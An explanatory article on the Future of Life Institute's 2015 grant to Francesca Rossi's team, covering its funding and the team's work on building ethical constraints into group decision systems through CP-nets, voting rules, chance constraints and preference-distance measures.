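# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant to Francesca Rossi for research on ethical principles in collective decision-making

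## The grant, the team and the problem they set out to solve

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that works on the risks of powerful new technologies, announced grants for 37 research projects on the safety of artificial intelligence. Francesca Rossi, a professor of computer science at the University of Padova in Italy, led one of them, "Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems". The recommended amount was $275,000, according to *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*, a profile on FLI's website (Kumar, 2016).

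The project dealt with decisions that people and machines make together, as a medical team does when it consults diagnostic software, or as passengers would in a shared driverless car. Computer scientists and economists already had many ways to combine several people's preferences into one choice, but those methods don't stop a group from choosing something dangerous or wrong. Rossi and four colleagues proposed to build safeguards against such choices into the methods.

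### Where the money came from

In January 2015 FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter in which leading researchers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded by pledging $10 million, and FLI set aside about $6 million of it for a first round of grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that followed the round closely, concluded that this amount would leave promising proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000.

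The two sums come to about $7.2 million. That fits the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the results and a plan to award about $7 million to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants. The institute's programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million, perhaps only because it counts awards made rather than planned. One policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge, described in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), received $1.5 million. The other 36 awards therefore averaged about $140,000 to $150,000, and Rossi's was nearly twice that.

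FLI recommended a grant of $275,000, but its grants were paid by a fund it advised at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Musk donated on the condition that his money be paid out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. FLI planned to support teams for up to three years, most of them starting in September 2015. Open Philanthropy reported in a review eighteen months into the projects that FLI issued the multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Grantees could have planned work and hiring more easily if the whole sum had been promised at once.

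The final total could have differed from the published one. The Future of Life Institute's grant database entry from February 2023, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, still lists only the recommended amount. The $2.9 million of project spending in the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) covers the whole organisation, so it doesn't show how much this project received. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, a member of the team, lists $28,494 in his curriculum vitae (2023) as Harvard's part of the project for 2015 to 2018, about a tenth of the recommended sum.

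### How FLI chose the projects

In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked applicants to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, with a rough budget and a CV, by 1 March 2015. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to choose the grants. FLI judged proposals by expected good per dollar and wanted research that ordinary funders such as the US National Science Foundation would probably pass over. It expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science and 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics. One of its sample questions was how a driverless vehicle should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost, which is close to what Rossi proposed to study.

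Open Philanthropy helped choose the grants as well as fund them. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy did not name them, so it is unclear whether Rossi's was one. It did report that some applicants were worried about who sat on the panel and that others were unsure which topics qualified. FLI had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, but Rossi's larger request was evidently funded anyway.

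Rossi was on FLI's scientific advisory board before the first deadline for proposals. FLI's announcement of Musk's donation in January 2015, which survives as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, names her and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as members. Russell also won a grant in the same round. Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter* on 1 February that Rossi had joined the board. Board members did not necessarily have any say over grants, and outside experts read the full proposals, but neither of Open Philanthropy's two accounts of the process mentions a rule for applicants with such ties. Rossi stayed on the board for years afterwards, and CERN's *Rossi, Francesca*, a biography from about 2021, lists it among her posts.

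By then Rossi was leading IBM's work on AI ethics. The link with IBM dates from the early months of the grant, when Rossi was publishing under both Padova and IBM's T.J. Watson research centre. FLI reserved its grants for universities and other non-profit institutions, and it made this award to Rossi at Padova.

### The team

Three of the five partners were computer scientists. Rossi worked on constraint solving, reasoning about preferences and computational social choice, which uses the tools of computer science to study voting and other group decisions. Kristen Brent Venable, of Tulane University and the Florida institute IHMC, worked on much the same subjects. Brian Williams of MIT had a background in space robotics and in scheduling under uncertainty, where a planner has to commit to a timetable without knowing how long each task will take.

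Greene trained as a philosopher and studies how people make moral judgments, partly by scanning their brains as they make them. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher with an interest in human rights, held a chair in politics, philosophy and law at King's College London from 2014 to 2020, according to the University of Oxford's *John Tasioulas*. Between them they covered how people judge and how they ought to, the two things a programmer of ethical rules would need to ask about.

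Rossi's January 2017 slides, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, also list six junior appointments. Andrea Loreggia, at Padova, was the only postdoctoral researcher. Napoleon Xanthoulis was a doctoral student in law at King's, and Kyle Dillon was a doctoral student in psychology. Alex Gain, Kyle Bogosian and Zac Bathen were undergraduates at Tulane. The project was small, with $275,000 over three years, or about $92,000 a year, for five institutions. Open Philanthropy estimated that $60,000 a year would not cover one graduate student.

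### Preferences, votes and constraints

The proposal assumes familiarity with agents and preference orderings. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot or a program. Its preference ordering ranks the possible outcomes from better to worse. The ranking must be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It need not be complete, so some pairs of outcomes may be unranked.

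Preference aggregation combines several agents' rankings into one collective decision, and a voting rule is a method for doing so. Different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose seven people who share a driverless car must choose between the motorway, the coast road and the road through town. Three rank them motorway, coast, town; two rank them coast, town, motorway; and two rank them town, coast, motorway. Under plurality, which counts only first choices, the motorway wins with three votes. Under the Borda rule, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none, so the coast road wins with nine points against six for each of the others.

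Theorists judge such rules by their formal properties. One is unanimity, which means that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the group's decision should respect that. Suppose the car is passing a school, it can go fast or slowly, and all seven passengers would rather go fast. Any rule with the unanimity property will pick the higher speed, even though the children outside the school had no part in the vote. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) argued more generally in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, a joint paper by all five partners, that a group which only aggregates preferences may reach outcomes that respect no ethical principle or safety constraint.

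One remedy is to forbid some outcomes. A hard constraint, such as "nobody is killed", is a condition that every acceptable outcome must satisfy. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees. If a care robot should bring a patient's medicine at noon, then noon satisfies the constraint fully, ten past twelve mostly and one o'clock hardly at all, so the robot's planner can allow a short delay for the sake of something else. As Greene and colleagues pointed out, a hard constraint is a soft constraint with only two levels, satisfied or not, so one formalism can express both.

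Soft constraints require somebody to assign the levels. People often find it easier to say which of two things they would rather have, and a conditional preference network, or CP-net, needs only such comparisons. *Moral Preferences*, Rossi's slides for a 2016 talk, gives the example of a meal with three features. The diner prefers fish to meat and peaches to strawberries. The preference over wine depends on the main course, with white preferred for fish and red for meat. Each statement holds all else equal, so it compares only meals that differ in that one feature.

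These four statements are enough to order the eight possible meals, though not completely. Fish with white wine and peaches comes out on top. To see what lies below it, change one feature at a time, always for the worse:

1. Fish, white wine, peaches.
2. Fish, red wine, peaches (worse, because white suits fish).
3. Meat, red wine, peaches (worse, because the diner prefers fish).
4. Meat, white wine, peaches (worse, because red suits meat).

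So fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right one, even though the diner never said that the main course matters more than the wine. Other pairs of meals stay unranked. For example, no chain of this kind connects fish, white wine and strawberries with fish, red wine and peaches, because the first meal has the better wine, the second has the better fruit, and the diner hasn't indicated which matters more.

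One could list all eight meals, but twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million outcomes. A CP-net needs only one small table per feature, as long as each feature depends on few others. CP-nets can also express preferences with some moral weight. Greene and colleagues mention a driver who prefers going slowly to going fast on a country road.

### What the proposal promised

Rossi thought researchers could adapt existing tools for reasoning about preferences and risk to represent ethical principles and safety constraints, according to her own account in *Great Innovative Idea* (Wright, 2016). In the technical abstract, which Kumar reproduces, hard constraints would express the basic ethical "laws". Further constraints on actions would cover the rest, in an order of priority that might change with the context, and a "conflict resolution engine" would deal with clashes.

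Hard constraints run into trouble as soon as the results of an action are uncertain. Every car journey carries some chance of killing somebody, so a strict ban on deaths would rule out driving. The team proposed to bound the risk instead, by means of what engineers call a chance constraint. Among all possible plans π, the system considers only those for which

Pr(π breaks the rule) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small limit fixed in advance, and it picks the one that best serves the agents' preferences. Say δ is one in a million. A ten-minute route with a risk of two in a million is then out, and a fourteen-minute route with a risk of half that limit is in, however badly the passengers want the four minutes. This was Williams's territory, and it is the part of the plan that rested most directly on existing engineering. The mathematics does not settle who should choose δ, or how.

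The team's boldest aim was to replace preference aggregation with a "constraint/value/ethics/preference fusion". This would ensure that the agents' preferences were consistent with the system's safety constraints, the agents' own moral values, and the ethical principles of the individuals and the group. Outside the school, it would have to exclude the higher speed no matter how the passengers voted. The team stated what the fusion should guarantee but left the procedure to be worked out in the research. Two passengers may hold principles that contradict each other or those of the group, and then no decision is consistent with all of them. In the project summary, the team expected shared moral values to make compromise easier, which is plausible but doesn't help when people's values differ.

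The abstract ends with two aims: to find ways for artificial agents to learn ethical principles, and to predict possible violations. In the 2016 slides, Rossi observed that writing rules by hand for every situation works only in very narrow domains, while a machine that learns by observing people could miss basic principles. She listed how to combine the two approaches as an open question.

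## How the papers proposed to bring ethics into group decisions

The team published its plan within months of the award. Greene and colleagues presented their joint paper in Phoenix in February 2016 at the conference of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. According to Wright, the paper was one of the winners of a "Blue Sky" competition for long-range ideas. It is five pages long and has no experiments or theorems.

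The argument starts from the risk that a vote based only on preferences will pick a harmful option. Ethical principles, like preferences, rank options. In the slides for *Moral Preferences*, Rossi described an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial ordering of actions, "not that different from what preferences define". If that is right, the existing tools for preferences and constraints might also represent ethics, and a system could reason about preferences and ethics together.

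The last step is a conjecture, because two things can have the same mathematical form and still need different treatment. A group can reasonably trade one diner's wish for fish against another's wish for meat, but most people wouldn't trade a child's safety against ten minutes of travel in the same way. The team knew this and left open how to combine the two kinds of ordering.

The January 2017 slides list five invited talks that Rossi gave on these ideas in 2015 and 2016. Three were at the academic conferences KI 2015, ACS 2016 and CONCUR 2016. The others were at TEDx Lake Como and a colloquium of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies AI risk.

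### Where ethics can enter a vote

An invented example shows how much a group's choice can depend on how the two orderings are combined. Five people sharing a driverless minibus must choose among four routes by plurality vote. The underpass is the quickest, but it is flooded, and driving through it breaks a safety rule. The school street is quick and permitted, but children are nearby. The ring road and the river road are slow and equally safe. Four passengers rank the routes underpass, school street, ring road, river road. The fifth ranks them school street, river road, ring road, underpass.

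| Place of ethics | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | The underpass gets four votes, the school street one | Underpass |
| One more voter | A sixth voter backs the ring road and loses | Underpass |
| Filter before the vote | The underpass drops out, and all five now put the school street first | School street |
| Ordering with priority | Only the two safest routes remain, and the ring road wins by four to one | Ring road |

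Greene and colleagues asked whether a system could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of an extra "dummy agent". However, the other agents can outvote it. With five votes instead of one, the dummy agent would defeat the underpass here, and with six it would win every vote in this minibus alone. No fixed number of votes suits groups of every size.

A filter is a set of hard constraints that votes cannot override. But it treats the school street and the ring road alike, because it permits both. Greene and colleagues called constraints "a very simple form of values" and thought that values often come in degrees.

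Rossi's slides sketch the option that gives ethics priority. One CP-net holds the moral ordering and another holds the preferences. The system merges them so that preferences count only where they are consistent with the ethics. In the minibus example, the passengers still had a say because two routes were morally equal. If the moral ordering had ranked every pair of routes, the passengers would have had nothing to decide, and the slightest moral difference would have outweighed any amount of inconvenience. So this approach works only if the moral ordering leaves many options tied or unranked.

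Ethics can also enter the process before anyone votes. In Rossi's diagram of a group of four, each agent has an ethical ordering as well as a preference ordering, and the group has a social ethics ordering and shared principles. Individual ethics alone is a weak safeguard, because passengers who see nothing wrong with the underpass will still vote for it.

Rossi also proposed that a moral voting system should have a kind of monotonicity. If one person moves to a more moral preference ordering, the collective choice should become more moral too. Plurality fails even a weaker version, which requires only that the choice not become less moral. Suppose seven passengers vote, with three putting the underpass first and four putting the school street first, so the school street wins. Two of the four then move the ring road to the top out of concern for the children. Now the underpass wins with three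 votes, against two for each of the other routes, so at least one of the two improvements must have made the outcome worse. Rossi named no voting rule that has the property. Stating it exactly also requires a way to tell which of two orderings is more moral, and for this Rossi turned to the economist Amartya Sen's idea of ranking preference orderings themselves.

### Matching moral theories to formalisms

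In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, a paper for a workshop at the next AAAI conference, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) considered which formalism suits which moral theory. They acknowledged FLI's funding, as the five partners had in the first paper.

They proposed hard constraints for Kant's ethics of duty. A program describes an action by giving a value to each of several variables, such as what a care robot does, when and to whom. The action is permissible if it is one of several that satisfy all the constraints, obligatory if it is the only one that does, and impermissible if it violates any of them.

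Weighted constraints suit utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. Each constraint assigns a penalty, and the program looks for the option with the lowest total. Fuzzy constraints instead rank an option by its worst score. Suppose a care robot scores two plans from 0 to 1 on comfort, privacy and safety. The first plan gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gets 0.6 on all three. If the penalty is the shortfall from 1, the first plan totals 1.1 and the second 1.2, so the weighted method picks the first. The fuzzy method picks the second, because its worst score is 0.6 and the first plan's is 0.1. Choosing a method is therefore a moral choice. Loreggia and colleagues wrote that "the fundamental question" is which properties a method for combining ethical scores should have, but they didn't settle it.

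Some moral theories rank actions without specifying how much better one is than another. For these theories, Loreggia and colleagues suggested CP-nets, which also suit cases where people's judgments of what is right depend on the context.

The researchers acknowledged that Kant's test for an action is very different from a list of forbidden combinations of values, so they suggested writing a separate set of constraints for each domain. They also acknowledged that, unlike soft constraints, CP-nets can't represent every partial ordering, so a CP-net may only approximate a person's moral ordering.

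Speed is another problem. If no features of a CP-net depend on each other in a circle, a program can find the best outcome quickly by taking the preferred value of each feature in turn. Comparing two outcomes is much harder, because the program has to find a chain of worsening changes between them. A car that can only choose between two catastrophes has to make this comparison immediately.

### Rules, estimates and judgement

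A formalism still needs ethical principles to represent. Greene and colleagues considered the three main Western ethical traditions and found problems with each. Rules of duty are easy to program but rigid. Calculating the best consequences is complex and may go wrong. Virtue, in Aristotle's sense of a trained character, is opaque, and nobody knows what standard to use when training it in a machine.

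They borrowed a way of combining the three from Greene's own field. In a well-known thought experiment, you can save five people only by pushing one person off a footbridge. Most people feel some conflict but refuse. Their refusal depends on the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, while the thought of saving the most lives depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with deliberate reasoning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex then seems to weigh the two responses against each other.

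A machine could have the same structure. One part would apply simple rules about actions, another would make limited estimates of costs and benefits, and a higher level would decide which to rely on. The parts could also be separate agents whose responses the group weighs. The system would begin by following the rules and learn when its own estimates were reliable, so it would not need impossibly large calculations or lifelong moral training.

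The paper doesn't explain how the higher level would learn. A system can learn when to trust its estimates only if someone tells it afterwards which decisions were right. Knowing how the brain settles such conflicts also doesn't show that it settles them well. Greene and colleagues offered the design as "just one example strategy".

Another part of the paper draws on legal philosophy, Tasioulas's field. The law shows that people can write down much of ordinary morality as rules, but following a rule sometimes leads to an unacceptable result. For example, a care robot that must never enter a bedroom without permission would leave an unconscious patient on the floor. In other cases the rules don't cover the situation, as when a visitor has already given the patient the noon dose. Aristotle thought that a good judge therefore needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement a rule by independent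 judgement.

Equity fits badly with the rest of the plan because a rule that judgement may override is no longer a hard constraint. A machine that can override its rules could also do so in the wrong cases. Greene and colleagues proposed to clarify the notion of equity before trying to build it into machines.

### Whether a machine can apply "don't kill"

They also raised the main objection to their own approach. A rule such as "don't kill" does not specify a machine's movements, so to apply it the machine has to know which movements would kill somebody in its situation. To estimate consequences, it has to represent all the actions open to it, and to act virtuously, it has to recognise what kind of situation it is in. All three approaches therefore "seem to require something like general intelligence", which nobody knew how to build.

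In reply, they proposed starting with simple rules about actions and rough estimates, which greatly reduce the number of responses a machine has to consider. By January 2017 the project had similarly narrowed its scope. Rossi listed two scenarios, self-driving cars and crowd-sourced navigation, and wanted principles for them that were close to implementation and that manufacturers could adopt. Engineers might then replace "don't kill" with a minimum distance from pedestrians. This makes the problem manageable, but the engineers do the moral reasoning in advance, and the machine has no guidance in cases they did not foresee.

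The premise was reasonable at the time. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues also thought that AI could not yet work from a dilemma described in words, so researchers would have to translate each case into a more abstract form. The language models of 2025 and 2026 can read such a description and usually tell which options would involve killing or lying, which removes much of the obstacle, at least for situations that somebody has put into words.

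Learned models can't provide the certainty that made hard constraints attractive. If a model fails to recognise one forbidden plan in a thousand, that plan gets through, however strict the constraint. The bound on risk in the original proposal would therefore have to cover the model's errors as well as accidents on the road. Loreggia and colleagues also worried that a system with learned ethics might be unable to explain its judgments and might pick up the biases of its training data, and both concerns still apply. Even a model that interprets two principles correctly needs some basis for choosing between them when they conflict.

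### Greene on driverless cars

Greene discussed such conflicts in "Our driverless dilemma", a June 2016 commentary in *Science* that Kumar lists among the grant's publications. The commentary accompanied a study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who surveyed 1,928 people online, according to Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. Most respondents thought it right for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but wanted their own car to protect its passengers.

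This is a problem for anyone who wants to aggregate preferences, because the same person ranks the options differently as a citizen and as a buyer. It is also a problem for manufacturers. As quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Trolley problem, again* (2016), Greene predicted that critics would blame manufacturers for cars that would kill their own passengers, and equally for cars that put passengers first. According to Kumar's summary, Greene thought manufacturers therefore had little incentive to be open about how they program their cars.

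Greene concluded that people must first make their own values clear and consistent, and asked for moral theories precise enough to determine which trade-offs are just. The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars* is a sceptical reply by the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who didn't believe philosophers could produce such precise theories. He expected drivers, manufacturers, insurers and regulators to muddle through to sensible agreements without a moral algorithm. This fairly describes how societies settle most safety questions, but a car's software will still determine what the car does when its brakes fail.

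Greene also expected people to think differently once cars formed a coordinated system instead of acting individually. Rossi's January 2017 slides also describe such a system, in which a central system directs many vehicles, whereas a navigation app only advises them. Rossi suggested "game theory rather than voting theory" for this case. Each driver's best route depends on which routes the others take, so there may be no shared list of outcomes to vote on.

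### Letting people's moral judgements vote

In the team's designs, ethics limits or guides what a group may choose. Other researchers proposed getting the ethics itself from a vote. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University led a separate FLI-funded project on building ethics into AI. He and his colleagues suggested collecting people's judgements on many dilemmas, training a model of each person's moral values, and letting the models vote. They hoped the group would judge better than any one member because individual mistakes would cancel out, although a prejudice shared by most members would not.

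Conitzer and colleagues also noticed that any ranking of outcomes, including Rossi's, can't separate two equally bad outcomes by what the agent did unless the description of each outcome includes the agent's action. For example, a runaway train will kill one person unless you divert it, in which case it will kill someone else. The two outcomes are equally bad, yet many people think it wrong to divert the train. The researchers suggested marking one option in every decision as the passive one.

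In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system of this kind. They wrote that, to their knowledge, the paper by Rossi's team was the first to connect computational social choice with ethical decisions. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should kill. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices between pairs of outcomes.

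The program describes each outcome *x* by 23 numbers, such as how many people die and whether they were crossing legally. For each voter it learns a list of weights β, one for each number, and the weighted sum β·*x* measures how acceptable the voter finds the outcome. People don't always choose consistently, so the probability that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is

Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference of 0 into 50 per cent and a difference of 1 into 84 per cent. The program then averages the weights of all the voters. In an emergency the car chooses the outcome with the highest score on the average weights.

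Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under the averaged model, this outcome always wins or ties for first place under plurality, the Borda rule and most other familiar voting rules, so there is no need to argue about which of these rules to use. But the rules agree partly because averaging has replaced a divided electorate with a single set of weights. Suppose two outcomes differ by one unit of a single feature, which seven voters in ten give a weight of +1 and three give −3. In a vote, about 59 per cent would choose the outcome with more of the feature. The average weight is −0.2, so the car chooses the other outcome.

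Cases like this were rare in the actual data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a sampled vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. These rates measure agreement with the modelled voters, who could still be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues called the system's decisions "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision is not necessarily ethical.

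The voters' judgements may also have been hasty. Noothigattu and colleagues conceded that visitors to the site might be poorly informed, and that letting gender or profession affect who dies is contentious. Some of these researchers later applied the method to the distribution of donated food in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time.

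The two approaches are compatible. Noothigattu and colleagues intended their vote as a last resort, for cases where every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. They hoped to add ethical principles over time and use the vote where the principles gave no answer. In the minibus example, a principle would first rule out the underpass, and the public's averaged judgement could then decide between the school street and the ring road. Someone would still have to write the principle, and a majority might disagree with it.

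## Measuring how far preferences stray from ethical priorities

In her 2016 sketch, Rossi gave ethics strict priority over preferences. A softer approach is to follow people's preferences unless those preferences stray too far from the ethical priorities. This requires a measure of how far apart two orderings are.

In their 2017 workshop paper, Loreggia and colleagues called for a way to measure how far preferences stray from ethical priorities. They started from Sen's claim that morality requires people to judge preference orderings. For example, a driver who likes speeding may admit that it would be better to like driving slowly. They proposed writing the moral code as a "moral CP-net" and ranking all other CP-nets by their distance from it.

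This is narrower than Sen's idea, because a distance measures how much two orderings disagree but not what they disagree about. Counting the statements that differ between two CP-nets isn't enough to measure that distance, because one small change to a CP-net can reverse the order of many pairs of outcomes.

### A procedure with two thresholds

The same researchers worked with Nicholas Mattei of IBM to turn the idea into a decision procedure, which they presented at a symposium at Stanford in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018). They also wrote two book chapters on the approach, "Value Alignment via Tractable Preference Distance" and "Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems".

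In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) summarise how the method works. The program computes the distance between a CP-net of the agent's preferences and one of the ethical priorities. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent follows its preferences. If not, the program moves down the agent's preference ordering until it finds a satisfactory compromise, meaning a decision that is within a second threshold of what the ethical priorities recommend. For example, one could count the features on which a decision differs from the ethically best one and allow at most one difference.

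The researchers also tested the procedure. According to the abstract of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, the quality of a decision, judged by the agent's own preferences, "does not significantly degrade" when the decision conforms to the ethical principles. The abstract includes no numbers, and the version in the proceedings of AIES 2018, a conference on AI, ethics and society, is one page long. The result must depend on the thresholds, since a loose threshold rarely changes a decision and so has little effect on quality.

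### Counting disagreements

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) studied the distance itself in a separate paper, *On the Distance Between CP-nets*. They started from the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two complete rankings put in opposite order. Three of the four researchers had worked on the FLI project, but this paper contains no acknowledgement of the grant.

CP-nets leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so the researchers added a penalty *p*. Each pair scores:

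- 0 if both orderings rank it the same way, or if both leave it unranked;
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways;
- *p* if only one of them ranks it.

The distance is the total score divided by the number of pairs that at least one ordering ranks, so it lies between 0 and 1. The penalty *p* must be at least 0.5 and less than 1. To see why it can't be lower, suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, Bob prefers coffee to tea, and Carla has no ranking. On this pair, the distance from Ann to Bob is 1 directly and 2*p* through Carla. The direct distance can't be the longer of the two, so *p* must be at least 0.5.

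The exact distance takes a long time to compute. Nine yes-or-no features give 512 outcomes and 130,816 pairs, and comparing even one pair can be slow. Loreggia and colleagues stated that no fast algorithm can decide whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP. But this can't apply to the CP-nets they worked with, which have no circular dependencies or redundant statements. Two such CP-nets are at distance zero only if their tables are identical, which is easy to check. It is plausible but unproven that the exact distance is hard to compute for these CP-nets.

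They therefore defined two approximations that use only the tables. Each row of a table gives the preference in one context, such as red wine when the meal is meat. The program expands the tables so that both CP-nets cover the same contexts, then finds the rows where their preferences differ.

O-CPD requires a single order of the features in which, for both CP-nets, no feature depends on a later one. It ranks outcomes as a dictionary ranks words, by the first feature, then by the second, and so on. This produces two complete rankings, and O-CPD is the share of pairs on which they disagree:

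O-CPD = Σ 2^(*m* − 1 − *q* + *f*) ÷ [2^(*m* − 1) × (2^*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over the rows that differ, and *m* is the total number of features. For each row, *q* is the number of features that the row's feature depends on, and *f* is the number that come after it in the order.

I-CPD needs no common order. It replaces *f* with *s*, the number of features that directly depend on the row's feature:

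I-CPD = Σ 2^(*m* − 1 − *q* + *s*) over the rows that differ ÷ the same sum over all rows

In the published formula, the lower sum has one term per feature instead of one per row. This is presumably a slip, because two opposite CP-nets could then score more than 1, which should be the maximum.

### What the distance misses

An invented example, which is not in the paper, illustrates the three measures. A care robot decides whether to bring a patient's medicine at noon or later, whether to bring food with it, and whether to ask for consent first. These three features are independent. The ethical priorities favour noon, food and asking. The ward manager agrees about noon and food but would rather the robot didn't ask.

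The eight outcomes form 28 pairs. The two orderings reverse the four pairs that differ only in consent, which adds 4 points. Another ten pairs are ranked in only one ordering, and with *p* = 0.5 they add 5 points, for a total of 9. Since 24 pairs are ranked in at least one ordering, the exact distance is 9/24.

| Place of consent in the feature order | Exact distance | I-CPD | O-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
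| First | 0.375 | 0.333 | 16/28 = 0.571 |
| Second | 0.375 | 0.333 | 8/28 = 0.286 |
| Last | 0.375 | 0.333 | 4/28 = 0.143 |

I-CPD comes close, but O-CPD varies by a factor of four depending only on the order in which the designer listed the features. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot would obey the manager if consent came last and look for a compromise if it came first. The example is a hard case for O-CPD, because its errors come from unranked pairs and independent features leave the most pairs unranked.

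The exact distance also has a problem, because it gives every pair the same weight, so a disagreement about food counts as much as one about consent. If the manager accepted asking for consent but wanted the medicine without food, the distance would again be 0.375. A designer could put the morally important features first and use O-CPD, but only where the dependencies between features allow that order.

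The procedure also has a gap, because the first threshold applies to the whole ordering while the robot's decision depends on the top outcome. Suppose the manager agrees with the ethical priorities except that, when the medicine comes at noon with food, the robot shouldn't ask for consent. The two orderings then rank only one pair in opposite order, and three more pairs count half, so the exact distance is 2.5/22, or about 0.11. Most thresholds would allow that. But the manager's favourite outcome is medicine at noon, with food and without consent, so the robot would skip consent every day. Applying the second threshold to every decision would close the gap.

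### Tests on random CP-nets

To test the approximations, Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from two to nine features. At nine features, computing the exact distance between two CP-nets took about 33 seconds, while each approximation took 27 milliseconds.

The researchers then tested how well each measure could tell which of two CP-nets was closer to a third. O-CPD was wrong in about 9 per cent of cases and I-CPD in about 13 per cent. Two simpler measures, which only recorded whether each row matched, were wrong more often. For CP-nets without a common order of features, where O-CPD doesn't apply, I-CPD was again more accurate than the simpler measures.

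They also wrote that their approximation was "never more than 10% away from the true distance". This is false for individual pairs of CP-nets, as the care robot example shows. Elsewhere in the paper they limited the claim to the average error, but even that is doubtful. I-CPD had an average error of about 7 per cent on larger CP-nets without a common order. But the scale on the chart for CP-nets with a common order runs up to 25 per cent, which suggests that some averages there were well above 10 per cent.

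Their formula for the average also lets overestimates cancel underestimates. For the robot, O-CPD is off by 52, 24 or 62 per cent, depending on where consent comes in the order, yet the formula gives an average error of only 11 per cent.

Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence in *CPMETRIC* because they measured the size of each error regardless of its direction. They trained a neural network, CPMetric, to estimate the exact distance using the tables and the pattern of dependencies. For each number of features from three to seven, they used up to 1,000 random CP-nets, 90% for training and the rest for testing.

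The same four researchers then tried CPMetric on the three-way comparison in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, a 2019 workshop paper. They described this comparison as the task that matters for ethics, since a system must judge whether a course of action is closer to the user's preferences or to the ethical constraints. Neither paper acknowledges the grant. The table gives the best result among three versions of the network.

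| Features | Average error, I-CPD | Average error, CPMetric | Correct comparisons, I-CPD | Correct comparisons, CPMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 91.8% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 89.9% | 85.1% |

CPMetric had smaller errors at every size, and at seven features it was more than 30 times as fast. But I-CPD was better at the comparisons. The researchers suspected that the network's errors went in random directions, so that it might overestimate one distance and underestimate the other. The network also needs exact distances to learn from, and these take too long to compute for the large problems where an approximation would be most useful.

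All these tests used random CP-nets because the researchers lacked real data. Most pairs of random CP-nets are a middling distance apart, whereas a reasonable person's preferences probably agree with a reasonable ethical code on most things. Nobody expressed an actual ethical code, such as a hospital's rules on consent, as a CP-net. The tests therefore show how well a program can estimate the distance, but not whether people would consider preferences at a large distance unethical. In later work, Rossi and others collected people's moral judgements about jumping a queue.

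The designer has to choose the two thresholds and the ethical priorities. Rossi and Mattei asked who should set the priorities, given that ethical views differ between cultures and change over time. They also doubted whether human values suit machines, which have abilities that people lack but feel no guilt or empathy.

### Distances and votes

The discussion so far has involved only one agent. The distance paper comes closest to the grant's aim of collective decisions when it considers a group that votes on one feature at a time. For example, the passengers of a minibus might first choose a road and then decide whether to stop for lunch along it. When each step has two options, the majority wins.

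Loreggia and colleagues wanted to justify this vote as a way of finding the nearest consensus, which is reached by changing the members' CP-nets until everyone agrees while keeping the sum of the changes, measured by O-CPD, as small as possible. If the best outcome under that consensus is always the winner of the vote, the voting rule is "distance rationalizable".

They showed that this holds if agreement means that all members end up with the same CP-net. The nearest shared CP-net matches the majority's preference in every row, so its best outcome is the one that wins the vote. To their knowledge, this was the first such result for preferences in a compact form.

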